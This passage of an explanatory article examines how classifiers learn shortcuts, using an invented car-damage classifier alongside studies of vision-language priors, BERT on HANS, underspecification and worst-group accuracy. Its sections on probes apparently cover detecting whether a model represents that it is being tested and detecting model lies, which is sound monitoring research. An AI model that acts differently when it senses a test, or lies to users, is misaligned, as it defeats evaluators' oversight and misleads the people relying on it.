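The team kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. As with Spurious ImageNet, this selection probably lowers the scores on the original pictures, especially GPT-4o's. The generated pictures are a fairer test, but the team had already used them to choose the cues, with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen-VL-Max as judges.

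Warning GPT-4o about misleading cues raised its score on the original pictures from 16.1% to 41.9%. Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small Qwen model on the generated pictures for some cues. Its accuracy on other cues rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but it lost about 14 points on ordinary questions. The team suggests that models need shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. But the cue pointed to a wrong answer in every fine-tuning picture, so the model may instead have learned to avoid the obvious answer. Fine-tuning on a mixture of misleading and helpful cues would test this.

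### Vision-language tests from 2026

*Seeing What Is Actually There* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models on ordinary pictures and on closely matched versions that break an expectation, such as a bird with the wrong number of wings. GPT-5 (2025) scored 78.3% on the ordinary pictures and 46.7% on the altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) scored 70.7% and 46.6%. The prompts mention what is usual before asking about the picture, so these drops may be larger than in normal use.

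Sun and colleagues sort answers into correct, biased and other. A biased answer is the one the model would give if it ignored the picture and relied on what is usually true. Sorting answers this way is more informative than measuring accuracy, because a blurred or confusing picture would also produce other kinds of wrong answer. The car classifier has only two possible answers, so the developer needs the agreement cells to make the same distinction.

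In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) generated both the ordinary and the altered pictures with Gemini, so any trace of the generator is in both groups. Two annotators labelled each picture without knowing the intended answer. The team then put solved examples in the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5", before asking about a three-legged peacock.

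With 16 examples, the largest Qwen3-VL model gained 27.2 points on the altered pictures and only 2.9 on the ordinary ones. This suggests the model could already detect the unusual features but had been giving the usual answer anyway. A general improvement at following the task would probably have raised the two scores more evenly, though the ordinary pictures had less room for improvement. On the leg-counting task, accuracy on ordinary animals fell by 6.3 points, so the examples may also have biased the model towards reporting oddities.

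*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorts existing photographs into the same four cells as the car test, by whether they contain the object and the cue. It trains models, including Qwen3.5-9B, not to report a missing object, using the photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Software labels each photograph for the cue, so people would need to check those labels before a final test.

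### Probes for awareness of being tested

A probe's input is a set of activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. Most probes are linear, meaning they compare a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. Like Sriuma's car classifier, a probe can learn a shortcut. For example, some researchers train probes to detect whether a model represents that it is being tested. They often use exam-style questions as examples of tests and chat messages as examples of normal use, so a probe can predict the label from the prompt's layout.

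*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) filled all four cells using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as tests.

| Prompts | Intended label | Layout | Probe trained on exam questions and chat | Probe trained on all four cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions from three benchmarks | test | structured | 98.8% | 98.5% |
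| Opening lines of MuTual dialogues | test | free | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' chat messages | normal use | free | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The chat messages rewritten as exam questions | normal use | structured | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The probe trained in the usual way followed the layout almost perfectly. Devbunova ruled out length and tone as other cues. The exam questions were longer than the chat messages (a median of 248 characters against 113), so she picked chat messages of matching length. She also had a model rewrite the messages in an academic tone without changing the layout, and the probe labelled almost none of them as tests.

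The model that rewrote messages as multiple-choice questions sometimes filled in an answer by mistake. With those answers left in, the probe labelled 55% to 70% of the rewritten messages as tests. After Devbunova removed the answers, it labelled 94% to 95% as tests. A developer who hadn't inspected the edits would have underestimated how much the probe relied on layout.

Devbunova concludes that the probe trained on all four cells learned the context, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Each test cell has its own sources, while both normal-use cells come from one collection of chats, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources instead. The prompts used to evaluate it came from the same sources as its training prompts, so the evaluation can't rule this out. A better check would use a dialogue collection that neither probe had seen, with some dialogues used as tests and others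 as ordinary conversation.

Using identical task text avoids this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds a probe from 16 pairs of prompts that present the same task either as a test or as a request for help, matched in style, length and topic. The probe could still respond to words such as "benchmark". *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) therefore combines several ways of announcing a test with several ways of suggesting normal use, all around the same task text. Whether the signal appeared to grow or shrink with model size depended on the wording. Averaging over several wordings can fix that, but adding more tasks can't. Similarly, it is better to photograph cars in many car parks than to take more photographs in the same one.

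### Probes for lies

A probe that works on new topics may still depend on format. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small model's lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The lies followed the same template on every topic, so the probe may have detected the template, as the paper acknowledges. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) varied the style instead. Probes with ordinary training were fragile to changes in style, but probes trained on several styles averaged an area under the curve of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles left out of their training.

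von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested earlier probes on models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. At first, every false answer followed an instruction to play a character and every true answer followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could succeed from the instruction alone. The team therefore also placed both answers after the same character's instruction.

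They then built three more test sets in which a suspected cue points the wrong way:

- Likelihood: earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, so the false answer is the more probable one.
- Persona belief: the prompt says that a character privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- Compliance: the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer is "(13)", which breaks the instruction, and the false one is "[11]", which obeys it.

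The table gives the area under the curve for five of the probes on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Probe's training data | Separate instructions | Same instruction | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after an order to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
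| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| The team's own: facts plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The four earlier probes score about equally well in the first column, but two of them fall below 0.5 when the instruction is the same for both answers. All four are far below 0.5 on compliance, so they mostly ranked the false answer that followed the instruction as more truthful than the true answer that didn't.

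The team's own probe was trained partly on questions the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so its perfect compliance score is unsurprising. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because its training data included no such characters.

A probe can also pass all three cue tests and still fail. On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on likelihood, persona belief and compliance but scored 0.171 on the characters with the same instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues infer that it probably relies on some other, unidentified cue.

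### When the intended rule is hard to state

An inspector can usually tell whether a car is damaged by walking round it, but it is harder to say whether a model playing a flat-earther is lying when it answers that the Earth is flat. Von Klinski and colleagues count this as a lie because it contradicts the model's "default belief", meaning what it says as an ordinary assistant. They confirmed each default belief by sampling five answers. They chose this definition for safety, since a user receives the same false statement whatever the reason for it.

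Someone else might define a lie as a statement that contradicts the beliefs of the character the model is playing. Under that definition, the true and false answers in the "same instruction" column would swap labels, and each score would become one minus its current value. The activations and probes would stay the same, but the score for the "Did you lie?" probe would rise from 0.328 to 0.672, and the score for the team's own probe would fall from 0.976 to 0.024.

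Devbunova's rewritten chat messages raise a similar problem. She labels them "normal use" because they began as users' requests, but they are now questions with four lettered options, which many people would call a test. If the label depends on a prompt's history and the text gives no sign of that history, no probe could reliably classify prompts by the intended rule.

Sometimes the designers haven't decided which feature the model should follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Whether that is a failure depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training levels didn't favour either. The test still shows that the agent relied on colour more than shape.

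Developers can reduce the problem by using broader labels. McCoy and colleagues often couldn't decide whether a HANS pair was a contradiction or neutral, so they merged the two into "non-entailment". They could do this because the shortcuts all predict "entailment". For lies, a developer could start with only the cases where the competing definitions agree, such as a false statement the model makes outside role-play. The role-play cases could then be reported separately under each definition.

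Pairs that differ only in a cue require less agreement about labels, because the developer only has to know that the change doesn't affect the label. Two people who disagree about what counts as a lie can still agree that changing "(13)" to "[13]" doesn't create one. The compliance test uses only "(13)" and "[11]". Adding "[13]" and "(11)" would cover all four combinations of bracket and sum, which would separate the effect of the brackets from that of the wrong sum. The wrong sums are still necessary, because a probe that gives every answer the same score would pass any test that changes only the brackets.

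## What targeted tests add to overall accuracy

Overall accuracy depends on the mix of test pictures as well as on the classifier. If *w* is the share of the test pictures that fall in a cell and *a* is the classifier's accuracy there, then

overall accuracy = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + *w*₃*a*₃ + *w*₄*a*₄

The table applies this to the invented four-cell results, using three mixes of pictures. The fleet belongs to an imaginary company that photographs its cars wherever customers park them.

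| | Intact, clean | Intact, cluttered | Damaged, clean | Damaged, cluttered | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the cell | 96% | 38% | 41% | 95% | |
| Share of validation data | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 95.5% |
| Share of four-cell test | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 67.5% |
| Share of fleet | 4% | 90% | 1% | 5% | 43.2% |

The classifier is the same in every row. Its accuracy falls from 95.5% to 43.2% only because pictures of intact cars in cluttered places increase from 0% to 90% of the test set.

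Overall accuracy leaves a lot out even when it is measured on the right mix of cars. A program that labels every car "undamaged" would score 94% on this fleet while finding none of the damaged cars. The invented classifier's overall accuracy of 43.2% also doesn't show that only about 8% of the cars it labels damaged are damaged.

The mix can also change which of two classifiers scores higher. A classifier that is right on 90% of the cars in every cell scores 90% on all three mixes. A developer comparing validation scores would choose the one that scores 95.5% instead, and the company would get 43.2% accuracy.

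### Equal scores, different classifiers

D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do about equally well on held-out data, even if they behave differently on other data.

They distinguish underspecification from a conflict built into the training data. For example, some photographs of skin lesions show ink marks that doctors made around lesions they thought were cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the picture doesn't show, so a network that ignores the ink can't reach the best held-out score, and we would expect every well-trained network to use the ink. In an underspecified case, a network that follows the intended rule can score as well as any other, and arbitrary choices such as the random seed may decide which rule a network learns.

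Sriuma's data might leave the choice of rule open, or the conflict might be built into the data. Retraining the classifier with ten seeds would help to tell which. If the false-alarm rate in car parks varied widely among the ten networks, the data would leave the choice open, and the developer could keep the best network and check it on fresh photographs. If all ten had similarly high rates, the conflict might be built in, or clutter might be easier to learn than dents.

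Training with different random seeds may not find every rule that fits the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, train several models together and penalise them for responding to the same features. On questions about pictures, they obtained three models that gave identical answers to most training and validation questions but apparently used different parts of the picture. They conclude that choosing the right model requires information beyond held-out accuracy, such as a validation set from a different source or an expert's knowledge of the task.

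D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test that can supply such information:

- A stratified test splits a test set by some feature and compares the model's performance in the parts. For cars, the feature could be the type of background, as in the four-cell test.
- A shifted test measures average performance on data that differ from the training data in a specific way, such as car photographs taken in snow.
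- A contrastive test compares the model's outputs within matched sets of inputs, such as one car photographed in front of two backgrounds.

A contrastive test can also check whether a model's score moves in the expected direction. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, trained two models with different designs on the same prostate-cancer records. Doctors expect the chance of survival to stay the same or fall as the cancer stage rises, if nothing else about the patient changes. Both models broke that rule, in very different ways. For cars, the equivalent rule is that adding a dent should never lower the score for "damaged".

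For a shifted test, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another image collection. The table gives average accuracies, with the standard deviation among networks in brackets.

| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, heavily pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
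| ImageNet, altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones, and a network's score on ordinary pictures was a poor predictor of its score on pixelated ones. Scores varied much less on ObjectNet, so accuracy can drop sharply without large differences between networks' scores.

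Some of the spread in scores among networks may come from which items happen to be in the test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 fine-tunings of a small BERT model on the MRPC task. The standard deviation was 0.80 points on the test set, but an estimated 0.21 across all data of that kind. The 15% of runs with the best validation scores were 0.09 points better than average on the test set. For a larger BERT model, most of the spread reflected real differences between runs (2.24 points on the test set and an estimated 2.08 overall). The best of ten car classifiers may likewise lead because of the particular photographs in the test.

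### One hundred training runs of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI and tested every run on HANS, a test set that separates sentence meaning from shared words. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples.

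| Test pairs | Lowest run | Average | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| HANS, lexical overlap conflict pairs | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Of these, subject and object swapped | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Of these, with a phrase such as "behind the manager" | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Of these, passives | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| HANS, subsequence conflict pairs | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| HANS, constituent conflict pairs | 3% | 13% | 24% |

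The MNLI scores all lie within 1.2 points of one another, and pairs of runs agreed on 93.1% of the answers on average. Nobody could have guessed from those scores that one run would get two-thirds of the swapped pairs right and another none. The single BERT run in the original HANS experiments got none right, which now looks rather unlucky.

The table also helps separate two kinds of fault. Every run failed on the passives, so that fault probably lies in the training data or in BERT itself. But results on the swapped pairs depended heavily on the seed.

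The spread is too large to be explained by the limited size of the test. With 5,000 lexical overlap conflict pairs and independent errors, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, but the observed one was 12. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the runs that did relatively well and those that failed lie in separate "basins", regions of low training error with higher error between them. This separation suggests that the runs had settled on different solutions.

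D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger BERT, using five pretrained versions and fine-tuning each 20 times. MNLI scores again stayed within about a point of each other. The rank correlation between MNLI and HANS scores was 0.07 (interval −0.14 to 0.27), so choosing the run with the best MNLI score would have been little better than picking one at random for performance on HANS. Scores on different language stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated, so a model that passes one test may well fail another.

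### Does in-distribution accuracy predict the rest?

A large body of evidence points the other way. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple statistical ones to large networks. They measured each model on held-out data from its own training collection and on data from elsewhere. In most of their comparisons, the two accuracies lay close to a line:

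Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ *a* · Φ⁻¹(held-out accuracy) + *b*

Here Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts for more than a rise from 50% to 51%. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the pair of datasets.

The line fit closely for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and a later collection made in much the same way, explaining 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models. For satellite pictures from later years, it explained 98.4%, even though accuracy on those pictures was measured only for the worst-performing region of the world. The fit was weaker for wildlife photographs from new cameras, at 88.1% for pretrained networks and 53.6% for networks trained from scratch.

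A developer could use the line to predict accuracy in a new setting from the held-out score, but that accuracy may be low. Fitting the line also requires data from the new setting and many models to test on it, so a developer with one car classifier and no photographs of car parks can't fit one.

Miller and colleagues also report a clear exception in Camelyon17, a dataset of small images of tissue, with and without tumour, from several hospitals. Among models with 95% accuracy on held-out images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs of each model did not remove the variation.

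Their mathematical explanation of the line shows why a conflict cell may also break it. It treats each class as a round cloud of points in a space with many dimensions, and the new data as differing by a shift in a random direction. A random direction is almost at right angles to the direction that any given classifier uses, so the shift hardly affects how the classifiers compare. The relation can break down if someone chooses the shift with knowledge of the classifiers. The developer of the car test chooses to reverse a cue because relying on it improves accuracy on the training data, so networks that rely on it more may gain accuracy on the validation data and lose it in the conflict cells.

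Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this pattern on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each with ten further seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, the versions with higher held-out accuracy did worse at the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they plotted only the versions retrained for ten passes, with all the networks on one graph, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

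The held-out accuracies covered a narrow range, and the inverse trend became obvious only after the team trained extra models with a method that forces them to differ. The team also found inverse relations on four of five other datasets without that method, which helps answer the objection that nobody would use the extra models. One of the four was Waterbirds, where using held-out accuracy to decide when to stop training clearly lowered accuracy on the other test.

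Invented numbers for the car classifier show how this can happen. Suppose one network uses only signs of damage, misses some faint scratches, and scores 93% in every cell. A second network also uses clutter, which raises its accuracy to 97% in the agreement cells and lowers it to 60% in the conflict cells. If 2% of the validation pictures are conflict pictures, the second network scores 96.3% overall, more than three points above the first, even though the first is the better network.

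A stronger cue in the training data can have a similar effect. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) reports that when the strength of the link between colour and class rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks rose by 4.2%, but the detection score for trucks on an unbiased test set fell by 21%. A shortcut may not be necessary. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features together can be enough to make the relation negative.

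The two sides of this dispute mostly studied different changes in the data. Overall accuracy is a good guide to accuracy on new pictures when the same cues go with the same labels as before. For the car classifier, that might mean pictures from a new camera at the same junkyards and showrooms. Pictures of intact cars in car parks reverse the link between a cue and its label, so Teney and colleagues' results are the more relevant warning for them.

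### Benchmarks that can show a shortcut

Testing on data from elsewhere is not enough if those data still pair the misleading cue with the label. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) cites an earlier finding, published with the 200,000-image benchmark NICO++, that previous benchmarks covered only a narrow range of changes. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) distinguishes between two kinds of benchmark. In Waterbirds, the face collection CelebA and coloured digits, the misleading cue is simple and its link with the label changes sharply. In collections like those of DomainBed, a widely used suite of seven image datasets, the changes are subtler and spread over many features. A classifier could do well on such a suite and still label most of the undamaged cars in a car park as damaged.

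The amount of training data also affects how much of the fault a benchmark reveals. With 500 training pictures, an ordinarily trained network scored 69.0% on the coloured digits in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, and a network that saw the digits only in grey scored 82.0%. With 2,000 pictures, they scored 90.0% and 93.0%. The benefit of a repair depends on the dataset used to measure it. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports that one method improved on ordinary training by 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on coloured digits.

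A large benchmark may contain conflict pictures, but too few to change its average accuracy much. Suppose someone collects 10,000 car photographs taken at night, in rain and in several countries, and 6% are conflict pictures. With the cell accuracies in the first table, the shortcut would lower the average by only about 3.4 points, and readers might attribute that drop to the rain.

The same effect appears in real results on HANS. Across 100 BERT runs, the models were right on 96% to 99% of the pairs in the agreement cells and on 5% to 28% of those in the conflict cells. Averaging the six main categories gives about 57%, which could also come from a model that is slightly better than guessing in every category. If the score on lexical overlap conflict pairs rose from 5% to 55% and nothing else changed, the average would rise by only 8 points.

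Adding more test conditions doesn't necessarily help. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses three versions of the coloured digits. Colour goes with the label as usual in two of them, and the link is reversed in the third. The models it tests do well on the first two and badly on the reversed one. A rule based only on colour would score 90%, 80% and 10%, or 60% on average. Adding a fourth version in which colour is right 70% of the time would raise that average to 62.5% without making the rule any better.

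### Worst-group accuracy

Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any one cell, avoids this kind of averaging. For the invented car classifier, it is 38% whatever the mix of pictures. The program that labels every car "undamaged" is 94% accurate on the fleet but has a worst-group accuracy of zero.

Sagawa and colleagues made the measure popular in 2020 with Waterbirds, the collection of birds pasted onto land and water. In its training pictures, 95% of the birds are on the background that suits them. A network that looked only at the background would score 95% on held-out pictures with the same mix and 0% on both land birds over water and water birds over land. The same team's training method, Group DRO, replaces the usual aim of a low average error with

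minimise the largest of *L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, *L*₄

where each *L* is the average training error, or loss, in one group. A network can't then make up for failures on water birds over land by doing even better on the common pictures.

Both the measure and the method require somebody to define the groups and label the pictures. Yang and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for assuming that the groups are known in advance. If a developer sorts cars only by damage and clutter, a failure on old cars can go unnoticed in all four groups. The groups can also be made up of people. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) notes that models may use gender or race as a cue, which leads to systematic errors on minority groups.

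Accuracy is also a coarse measure for small groups. If only three validation pictures show intact cars in clutter, accuracy on them can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Delzer and Bender found that having too few such pictures made validation data unreliable for choosing among repaired models.

Worst-group accuracy tends to be too low because it is the lowest of several noisy estimates. With four cells of 50 cars each and a true accuracy of 90% in all of them, it would be 4 or 5 points too low on average, and with 20 such cells, nearly 9 points. A developer who splits the test by clutter, age, weather and dirt will nearly always find some cell that looks bad, and should retest the worst one on new photographs before trying to explain it.

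### What an overall score does better

A company that wants to know how many mistakes to expect needs an average over the pictures it will actually take. A developer testing with 400 photographs could take 100 for each cell or draw all 400 at random from the fleet.

| | 100 per cell | 400 at random from the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Intact, clean | 100 | about 16 |
| Intact, cluttered | 100 | about 360 |
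| Damaged, clean | 100 | about 4 |
| Damaged, cluttered | 100 | about 20 |
| Margin of error on fleet accuracy | about 9 points | about 5 points |

The four-cell test can estimate fleet accuracy if the developer weights each cell by its share of the fleet. But 90% of the weight then falls on 100 photographs, so the estimate is less precise than the random sample's. It also assumes that the test cars resemble the fleet's cars in each cell. The random sample needs neither weights nor that assumption, but it includes only four damaged cars in clean places, too few to reliably estimate how often the classifier misses damage there.

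A random sample can also contain problems that nobody thought of. Suppose 3% of the fleet's cars carry advertising stickers that the classifier mistakes for damage. About 12 of the 400 random photographs would show one. The four-cell test might include none, because its inclusion rule excludes anything that could confuse the comparison. The overall score won't show that stickers are the cause, so someone has to look through the errors. The sticker errors would be easy to overlook among the hundreds of false alarms in car parks, but they could be most of the remaining errors once the classifier's car-park problem is fixed.

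### A report with both kinds of result

A useful report lists the overall scores next to the cells, with the number of photographs for each. This one uses the invented results and two more invented samples.

| Test | Photographs | Accuracy | 95% interval | Share of fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation data, same sources as training | 1,000 | 95.5% | 94–97% | |
| Random sample of the fleet | 400 | 43% | 38–48% | 100% |
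| Intact, clean | 100 | 96% | 90–98% | 4% |
| Intact, cluttered (worst group) | 100 | 38% | 29–48% | 90% |
| Damaged, clean | 100 | 41% | 32–51% | 1% |
| Damaged, cluttered | 100 | 95% | 89–98% | 5% |

Below the table, the developer should state the decision threshold, how the photographs were chosen, and which cues the test covered. A list of suspected cues it did not cover, such as age or file traces, is just as useful to a buyer. If the developer trained several networks, it should report the lowest and highest result in each cell and identify the network the customer is getting. The 100 BERT runs are a good reason not to report only the average.

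The developer can also check the two kinds of result against each other. Weighting the four cells by their shares of the fleet predicts 43.2% accuracy, and the random sample gives 43%, so the cells seem to account for the errors in use. If the random sample had given 30%, the gap would be too large for the two margins of error together to explain easily. The developer would know that something outside the four-cell test was causing mistakes, and could look for it in the photographs that the classifier got wrong.
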